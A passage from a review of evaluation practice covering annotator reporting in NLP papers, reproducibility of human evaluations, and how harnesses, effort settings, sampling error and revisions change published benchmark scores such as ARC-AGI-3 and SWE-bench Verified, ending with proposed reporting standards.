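Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found that papers consistently gave more detail about annotators who built a dataset than about those who evaluated a model's output. The evaluation studies more often left out recruitment, payment, training and quality control, and the gap lasted throughout the period.

A statistical model gave a similar result. It predicted whether a paper reported at least one of four things: training, removal of bad annotations, a method of settling disagreements, or an agreement statistic. The purpose of the task mattered much more than the year of publication. Some of this difference may be legitimate, since a team that averages ratings from 1 to 5 doesn't need to settle disagreements. But there is also a gap in the Reportage Score, which is designed to leave out attributes that don't apply.

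One likely reason is that a dataset is the main product of its paper and other researchers will inspect it, while a human evaluation may take up a few paragraphs in a paper about a new model. Benchmark papers often include both a dataset and a human evaluation, so they may describe the question writers in detail and the graders only briefly, as GDPval's main text does.

### The 2022 checklist

In 2022, ACL introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Most kinds of reporting were more common afterwards.

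| Attribute | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

This comparison does not show that the checklist worked, because reporting was already improving. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore projected the 2018–2021 trend forward and compared it with the actual scores. Scores stepped up modestly in 2022, then rose more slowly than before. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

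They suggest two explanations. Opposite trends in different kinds of studies may offset each other in the average, or the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. The checklist was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their reporting before 2022.

The researchers also considered whether a change in the mix of papers caused the slowdown. Papers that evaluate model output tend to report less, and they became much more common after 2022. However, scores for evaluation papers and dataset-building papers leveled off at about the same time, so the change in mix cannot fully explain the slowdown.

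The checklist may still have had a smaller benefit. Before 2022, papers at ACL and NAACL scored lower than those at EMNLP, another large NLP conference, but were catching up. Afterwards, their scores stayed similar across all three. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think the checklist may have helped to standardize reporting.

The evidence is too weak to rule out a larger effect. The data cover only four years on each side of the change, and conferences adopted the checklist at different times. There is also no comparison group of similar papers whose authors had no checklist, so it is impossible to know whether the earlier improvement would have continued anyway.

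### How accurate the audit is

Gemini's alpha averaged about 0.6 but varied widely between categories. It was 0.858 for age and 0.784 for payment rate, which a paper either gives or doesn't. It was only 0.399 for expertise and 0.384 for the source of annotators, even though papers report these two attributes most often. People also found expertise difficult, with an alpha of 0.353, partly because papers describe it vaguely.

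Some of these disagreements do not affect the reporting rate. For example, if Gemini codes expertise as high and the key codes it as medium, both count as reported. The 77.5% figure is more vulnerable because it depends on Gemini distinguishing tasks that need no expertise from papers that do not mention expertise.

The answer key may also make Gemini look more accurate than it was on the full set. The researchers started with 61 papers and dropped 20, either because they could not agree on the number of tasks or because the paper had more than three difficult ones. A benchmark paper with separate teams of writers, reviewers and graders could easily be complicated enough to be dropped. Papers on open-ended generation, in which a model writes free-form text, are the closest to rubric-graded benchmarks. They make up 44% of the main audit but only about 10% (four papers) of the answer key.

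The keyword search favors papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and those papers may describe it better than most. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their set with a random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 involved annotation. The significant differences averaged 5.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction, but a few were as large as 16 to 18 points. The main audit also leaves out general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where many benchmarks appear.

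### A survey of conversation benchmarks

A much rougher survey covers benchmarks directly. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compares its new benchmark with 21 earlier ones, including some that test factual knowledge. One column of the comparison shows whether the documentation describes the qualifications, recruitment or background of the people who wrote or graded the material. Only three of the 21 are marked "yes".

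That rate is less alarming among benchmarks that used people to grade model outputs. By the survey's coding, only seven of the 21 did so, not counting one that had people check a sample, and those seven include all three with a "yes". A "yes" could also mean anything from a single sentence to a full description. The survey's authors had an interest in the comparison, since their own benchmark gets a "yes" for disclosure. The survey may also contain mistakes, as it lists 53 conversations for their benchmark while the main text describes 800.

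Subasic and colleagues work for Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and found their writers and annotators there. Their main text says that the writers had high success rates on Upwork, passed a paid trial, and came from fields such as education and copywriting. It says much less about the people who graded the models' replies. They came through an agency, received market rates and took part in a paid pilot, but the text doesn't describe their backgrounds. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the same imbalance across NLP.

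### Trying to repeat earlier evaluations

Missing details also prevent other researchers from repeating an evaluation to check its result. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found this in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* when they looked for human evaluations that several laboratories could repeat. They searched for papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded any that needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than $2,000 in evaluator payments.

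| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
| Author replied to a request for information | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Complete information for at least one experiment | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers had enough public information for someone to repeat the study. The type of participant was unclear in 37 papers, and the number of participants was unclear in 59. When authors replied but could not help, the most common reason was that they had left the position they held at the time, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files.

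Belz and colleagues found flaws in five of six experiments while preparing to repeat them. In the later *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, Thomson, Reiter and Belz report flaws in every experiment they selected. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs, excluded participants without a set rule, or published incorrect numbers. A fuller description of the annotators would not reveal most of these errors.

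Belz and colleagues gave up on exact repetition. They decided instead to standardize each experiment, correct any errors in it, and have two laboratories run it.

### What the repeats found

This work is part of the ReproHum project, which has published many of its results through ReproNLP, a series of events where teams repeat earlier evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, each comparing an original evaluation with one or two repeats.

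Their main measure is a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. For two studies, it almost exactly equals the gap between the scores as a percentage of their average. In one experiment, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. One system scored 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat. On a scale that starts at 0 instead of 1, these scores become 3.71 and 2.85. The gap is 0.86 and the average is 3.28, so the coefficient is about 26%.

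The organizers call a result good up to about 10, medium from 10 to 30, and poor above that. By this scale, 8 of the 26 sets were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. A medium result can still preserve the ranking. In the readability experiment, all three sets of questions and answers scored lower in the repeat but stayed in the same order.

The results of an experiment on factual accuracy changed much more when it was repeated. Two evaluators in each study checked definitions of scientific terms, using the internet if they wished. In the original, both evaluators found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the first system's clear lead disappeared and there was almost no difference between the three. With only two evaluators, one unusually strict or careless person could have caused much of the change.

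When a study can't be reproduced, missing information about the original makes the cause harder to find. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluent a model's text was. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its pool of participants or their individual answers. The new participants were more inclined to prefer one system's text. It is hard to tell whether they were a different kind of people or the original result was unreliable.

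Two repeats of the same evaluation can also contradict each other. Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined three such cases in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*. In one, which evaluated summaries of basketball games, the reference summaries ranked first and a template-based system last in both the original and one repeat, but the template-based system ranked first in the other repeat. The ReproNLP results list coefficients of only 20 to 22 for this evaluation, which count as medium, so the coefficient alone can fail to show a reversed ranking.

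Huidrom and Belz had groups of language models redo each evaluation. In all three cases, the models' results strongly agreed with the repeat that matched the original and strongly disagreed with the other repeat. The researchers conclude that the repeat that didn't match is probably wrong, perhaps because its evaluators happened to be unusual.

This is a reasonable first check, but the models provide less independent support than their number suggests. In one case, the researchers formed nine groups of four from the same six models. Another case compared only three systems, and two random rankings of three systems match one time in six. The models may also share a bias with the original evaluators, in which case the repeat that disagrees could be the correct one.

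Across the 26 sets, evaluations with more people tended to be easier to reproduce. Comparing outputs directly was more reproducible than rating each one separately, with an average coefficient of 16.35 against 23.06. In seven of the nine sets with a coefficient below 11, evaluators had at most three possible answers. The two worst results came from tasks in which people had to count facts or repetitions in a text.

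The small number of possible answers is encouraging for rubrics made up of yes-or-no criteria. But the experiment on scientific definitions also used a yes-or-no question, and its coefficient was 58.71. These few studies differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show which feature made a result easier to reproduce.

The original authors had also agreed to let ReproHum use their experiments and supplied very detailed information, which most authors in the 2023 search did not do. That search did not cover evaluations by doctors or other specialists, so the results provide little evidence about how reproducible expert grading would be. No team from outside the project took part in 2025, and Belz and colleagues expect that year's event to be the last.

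## How benchmark scores are reported

Two runs of the same evaluation can give different results because different people did the judging. Even without human judges, a score depends on the evaluation set-up, including how much reasoning the model does, and readers often see the score without a description of the set-up.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark and reported that people can solve every game. Software calculates the score from the player's actions, so differences between scores can't come from a rubric or a grader.

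In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

The foundation had explained the two set-ups in September, when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

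| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

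The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only about 3 on the Provider Adapter. Oddly, the Standard harness score at low effort was half the score at no effort. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the dip could be chance.

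The percentages are also easy to misread because they compare the model's efficiency with that of human players, rather than giving the share of games solved. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them.

After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW repeated the comparison and later corrected it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

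Readers could make the same mistake with ARC Prize's summary table, *Results*. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in one column and has no column for the harness. The foundation promises in its testing policy to label each result clearly.

### Why developers want their own set-ups

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One of the settings OpenAI turned on keeps the reasoning, and the other summarizes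 old material.

OpenAI says it trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so a test without them is a poor measure of what customers get. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

Both arguments are sound because the two set-ups measure different things. Someone choosing a product wants to know how well the model works with the features that come with it. A researcher comparing models from several companies wants to keep everything else the same, although even a minimal interface can suit one company's models better than another's. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results.

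Some set-ups are too customized for either purpose. According to the technology blog Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every API user, if the settings and cost are reported, but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark. In Noqta's example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness engineered for particular public games, so the 97.1% reflects the engineers' knowledge of that game.

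ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. The model built maze solvers and planners. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A custom set-up is acceptable if readers can tell how much it contributed to the score. They need to see the standard score beside the custom one, the harness code or a full list of settings, the effort level and the cost. They also need to know whether anyone tuned the harness on the benchmark's own tasks. If a table includes rival models, they should be run with their developers' recommended settings.

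ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra meets most of these conditions. The first paragraph of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9%. The announcement has footnotes with caveats on each metric, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, but a figure in the first paragraph reaches more readers than a footnote.

### Other choices that change a score

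GDPval, the benchmark of professional work, shows how hard it is to treat models from different companies equally. Patwardhan and colleagues tested each model with a set-up that suited it, so the set-ups differed. They ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to include its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and several extra software libraries.

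They also wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, for example by converting files to images and looking at the layout. The share of runs in which it inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A team that improves the prompt only for its own model could create a 5-point lead without any difference in ability.

The choice of tasks can also change the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize does not publish but sends to the companies' servers during testing. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so it expects lower scores on them. GPT-5.6 Sol may have benefited from public material about those games, or the difference may be chance, since there are only 25 public games.

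Leaving out a few tasks usually matters less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks, but the research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solves 400 of the 484 tasks scores 82.6%. Its score on all 500 would be between 80.0% and 83.2%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solved. Epoch AI also made major changes to its software for the benchmark in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the changes are not directly comparable.

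Allowing more attempts per task can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A benchmark can also allow many attempts but accept only one final answer, which raises the score less because a correct attempt may not be the one chosen.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports a score of 75.7% with 6 samples per task. With 1,024 samples per task and 172 times as much computing power, o3 scored 87.5%, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Both results are scores for o3, but few users would pay for the computing power used in the second.

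Correcting a benchmark's tasks, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, or changing the grader can also shift scores by several points. Anyone who cites an older score needs to check that the benchmark version and the grader are the same.

### How much of a difference is chance

Even with an identical set-up, a score has sampling error. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the human professional's or better. The model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. If all the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be:

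√(0.476 × 0.524 / 1,980) = 0.0112

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about ±2.2 percentage points. But comparisons on the same task are not independent. If a task suits the model, the model will probably do well on all three attempts, and most graders will prefer its work. In the extreme case, all nine comparisons on a task would always have the same result, so the effective sample size would be 220 and the interval would be ±6.6 points.

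The real figure depends on r, the correlation between two comparisons on the same task. With n tasks, m comparisons per task and a win-or-tie rate of p:

variance of the score = p(1 − p) / (n × m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The table gives 95% intervals for GDPval's design and for two larger ones.

| Correlation (r) | 220 tasks, 9 comparisons each | 220 tasks, 90 comparisons each | 440 tasks, 9 comparisons each |
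|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.2 | ±0.7 | ±1.6 |
| 0.1 | ±3.0 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 |
| 0.3 | ±4.1 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 |
| 0.5 | ±4.9 | ±4.7 | ±3.5 |
| 1 | ±6.6 | ±6.6 | ±4.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of tasks narrows the interval more than collecting ten times as many comparisons on the same tasks. Each comparison takes over an hour, so the choice makes a large difference to the total time required.

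A team that has the individual results doesn't need to estimate r. It can calculate the win-or-tie rate for each task, then divide the standard deviation of those 220 rates by √220 to get the standard error. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends grouping related results in this way for language-model benchmarks. The groups may need to be larger than single tasks. GDPval has five tasks for each of 44 occupations, and if the same graders judged several tasks in an occupation, a strict grader would affect all of them. The real interval could then be wider than the one calculated by task.

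Miller also advises comparing two models task by task. Suppose each model's score has an interval of ±4.1 points, and their results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks because both tend to do worse on the same tasks. Treating the scores as unrelated gives an interval of ±5.8 points for the difference between them. Using the difference on each task gives ±4.1 points, because the shared difficulty cancels out. If one model led by 5 points, only the task-by-task interval would exclude zero.

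Published benchmark results often don't report how uncertain the scores are. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Scores from a single run, such as those on ARC Prize's leaderboard, give no direct evidence of how much a second run would differ.

### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, took it down, and republished it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the numbers for five metrics had changed. Some changed again by the next day.

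| Model and metric | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimate of "available model performance". The ExploitBench change doesn't fit that description, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers could not buy. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the 5.5%.

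The mathematics scores, along with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%, are all consistent with a test of 41 problems. If the test had 41 problems, Claude Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34. A score of 83% on a test of that size has a 95% interval of roughly ±12 points, so a change this large could easily come from running the model again, which readers who saw only percentages would have had no reason to suspect.

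Readers can't make even that rough calculation for the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical document about the model, does not give the number of test items. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% would have an interval of about ±1.8 points, only slightly smaller than the fall to 2%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about ±0.6 points, and sampling error alone would not explain the fall.

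The choice of effort setting also changed a reported score. OpenAI gave journalists a draft that listed GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published version listed 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result for maximum effort on the Provider Adapter. The published figure is close to ARC Prize's 99.9% result for high effort, the best of the six settings. The announcement includes a disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

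Picking the best of several noisy results tends to make the score too high. If all six settings were equally good and each result had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 2.5 points above the true score on average. Naming the effort level for each score, or using one level throughout, would let readers allow for this.

Reuel and Hardy suspect that companies rerun evaluations under different conditions until the scores improve, a practice known as benchmaxxing. The revisions to this announcement don't establish that this happened. Several scores returned to their original values, and the revised announcement raised the scores of two Claude models on HealthBench Professional. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, while the model version, harness and grading are still changing.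 He would like companies to report what they changed whenever they revise a score, which would have answered most of the questions about this announcement.

### Results that stay private

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models, had let some companies test versions privately. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

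If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would score about 20 points above its true rating. The platform replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. That prevents a company from advertising the score of a variant it never released, but the chosen model's early votes may still overrate it, because luck in those votes helped get it chosen. Votes collected after the choice don't have this bias, though they may still favor a company that used the private tests to learn what style of answer visitors like.

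Llama 4 also prompted a dispute about which version of the model had earned the published scores. Meta denied reports that it had boosted them by using an internal version instead of the public one. According to Forlini, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results had been "fudged".

Companies can also leave out whole benchmarks. OpenAI created GDPval but reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Possible reasons include the cost of about 2,000 hours of expert grading and a disappointing result. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, found the model about 80 rating points worse than its predecessor on a benchmark of economically weighted tasks. That is a reason to question the omission, but it does not show why OpenAI left GDPval out. A company could avoid such suspicion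 by listing the benchmarks it reported last time and explaining why any are missing.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI gave reasons when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for its frontier models. It had published the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection from an older set of coding problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

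After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, to find out whether they were hard or faulty. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. According to a summary by Gerek and colleagues, some tests required details of the original programmer's fix, and others checked for features that the problem statement never mentioned.

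These percentages correspond to about 138 tasks audited and 82 found faulty, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that wrote correct code for every task but failed all 82 faulty tests would score 83.6%. The top score was already close to that. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that models usually pass.

The other problem was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Contamination makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that remembers the original fix can reproduce the details those tests require, while a model that solves the problem in its own way would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

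The evidence supports OpenAI's decision, though a developer that chooses which benchmarks to report can also benefit from the choice. OpenAI later audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and found similar faults, estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. SWE-bench Pro is not necessarily worse than the old benchmark, because the old benchmark's 16.4% is a minimum, while the 30% is an estimate for the whole set.

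Other groups still use SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI lists it but marks it "Flawed". Gerek and colleagues tested their rubrics on it because it offers thousands of patches with known test results. A benchmark can be useful for comparing patches within a task even after its overall score stops distinguishing between the best models.

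## Proposed standards for rubrics, annotators and reporting

OpenAI published its audit of faults in SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark. Several groups have proposed standards that could reveal such faults sooner, or at least give readers enough information to suspect them. Some requirements concern disclosure, such as stating how often a paper's graders agreed. Others concern quality, such as a minimum level of agreement, or verification, in which someone outside the team confirms what the paper states.

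### What the proposals require

After their audit of NLP papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommended a minimum set of details to report about every annotation task. An older template, Shimorina and Belz's *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), now at version 3.0, is an online form for recording how researchers ran one human evaluation. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions and notes that researchers can answer most of them before the study begins. Answering them early would make it harder to change the plan quietly after seeing the results.

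*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on how well a team runs the evaluation. Its checklist includes questions such as whether graders had to pass an exam.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but many of its 28 criteria would suit other subjects.

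Government bodies have also produced guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, released draft voluntary guidance for comment in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks, so it does not cover how to build one.

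The table compares five of these proposals with EnterpriseVal, the protocol for testing AI systems inside companies.

| Proposal | Rubrics | Annotators | Results | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Access to the guidelines | Source, number, training, expertise, language proficiency, pay | Number of items, annotators per item, quality control | Disclosure |
| *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* | Which quality graders assess, how, and what they see | Type, background, training | How many outputs, how researchers chose them and processed the responses | Disclosure |
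| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Who wrote the rubric and how the team checked it | Qualifications, number, recruitment, blinding | Agreement, checks on any model grader, uncertainty, human baseline | Disclosure |
| Elangovan and colleagues | Simple tasks, and guidelines that experts can follow independently | Entrance exam, then further test questions and attention checks in each batch | Agreement examined item by item | Quality |
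| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | The same rubric for every model, with a record of each revision | People check a representative sample of the model grader's verdicts | Uncertainty, full logs, version numbers | Both |
| EnterpriseVal (Ali and colleagues) | Revision if kappa is below 0.6 | At least two blinded practitioners, and a third to settle disagreements | Pass marks set before anyone sees the results | Quality |

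The network sets no minimum qualifications for the people who check a model grader. An evaluator could therefore have office staff check medical verdicts and still follow its guidance.

Other proposals are narrower. McCaslin and colleagues say that the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025), for benchmarks of AI agents, requires authors to disclose a benchmark's limitations, how they dealt with them, and how readers should interpret the results. BetterBench is a framework for assessing benchmarks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) class it as covering only part of what an evaluation report needs.

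Another 2025 paper recommends standards for human baselines, because some companies claim that a model scores "above human average" without clearly defining which humans they mean. STREAM similarly requires a report to describe who the participants were, how the company recruited them, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti added experts' scores to a Google chart that compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on one test, about virology, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so the comparison made the model look better than it was.

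### What disclosure can and can't do

McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed. A company that never compared its model grader with people can still earn full credit on that criterion by briefly explaining why. On agreement between human graders, a company earns half credit for stating that agreement was high without giving a figure.

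Disclosing a test's format can still change how readers interpret its scores. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using a format in which each question has one correct option. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores alone suggest that o3 had not improved, but readers who know the format can at least suspect that the easier version had stopped distinguishing between the models.

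Quality requirements affect the benchmark more directly, but a checklist does not necessarily enforce them. For example, Elangovan and colleagues ask whether graders took an exam, and a team can truthfully answer "no". The exam becomes a requirement only if a journal, customer or regulator rejects that answer.

### Adoption

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which McCaslin and colleagues describe as perhaps the most successful machine-learning reporting standard. Conferences have widely adopted such checklists, but the audit of NLP papers found no evidence that practice improved substantially immediately after ACL introduced its own.

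STREAM's effect has not been measured, but there is a baseline. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025, before it existed. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven even partly. The missing items included an example question and full details of how the company had prompted the model.

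The count of 16 overstates how well any single report did, because it combines the best parts of all three. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Repeating the exercise on reports from 2026 would show whether reporting has improved, but not whether STREAM was the cause.

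Official guidance is also recent. The network's July guidance still linked to NIST's initial draft. That month, NIST released a separate draft with templates for public documentation of AI systems and took comments on it until September 16. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than either document because it requires evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible.

McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague checklist questions with specific ones to try to address a common objection, that people fill in checklists without changing what they do. People can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with a sentence that no reader could use, but a question about the test writers' subject experience needs a concrete answer. That answer could still be false, though readers can challenge it more easily than a vague one.

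Ghosh and colleagues think the work of filling in forms has limited adoption. Their system, Evaluation Cards, automatically collects information from benchmark papers, public repositories and databases of results, and shows readers what is missing. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the run, such as a prompting or sampling setting. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers 0.0%. The software may have missed some information, so these percentages do not directly measure how much researchers disclose.

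Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Automatic collection can expose such conflicts, but it cannot recover facts that nobody published, such as how a team chose its graders.

### Testing the rubric before using it

A pilot can reveal problems with a rubric before they affect a published score. Elangovan and colleagues describe a three-stage method for improving instructions, using the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers first look for ambiguous cases, such as a toy dog, a wolf, or a dog that is only partly visible. The team then decides how to label some of these and adds them to the instructions as examples. The real annotation begins after that.

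For a medical rubric, pharmacists could look for answers that a criterion does not clearly cover, such as one that recommends paracetamol without a dose. The rubric's writer could then decide how to score such answers before graders disagree about them.

A pilot can also test the rubric's format, since the evidence on format conflicts. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting text into separate facts when people check accuracy, because fluent writing can make false statements seem true. But when researchers at RAND compared methods of grading with language models, splitting the criteria gave consistently less accurate grades than simpler approaches. A standard requiring one format for every grader would therefore be premature.

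The pilot should not use the answers that will produce the published score. Otherwise, the team may revise the rubric until its preferred model does well. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests that evaluators adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of a benchmark's questions and keep the rest for the final score. With 200 questions, that might leave 50, which would widen the 95% interval from about ±3.5 points to ±7 if scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. For a rubric, it may be better to pilot on an older model's answers and keep all 200 questions for the final score.

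#### Two rubrics for some of the tasks

The network also suggests that evaluators consider using several rubrics. A new rubric can change a task's score much more than repeated grading does, so a second, independently written rubric is a useful test, though not every task needs one.

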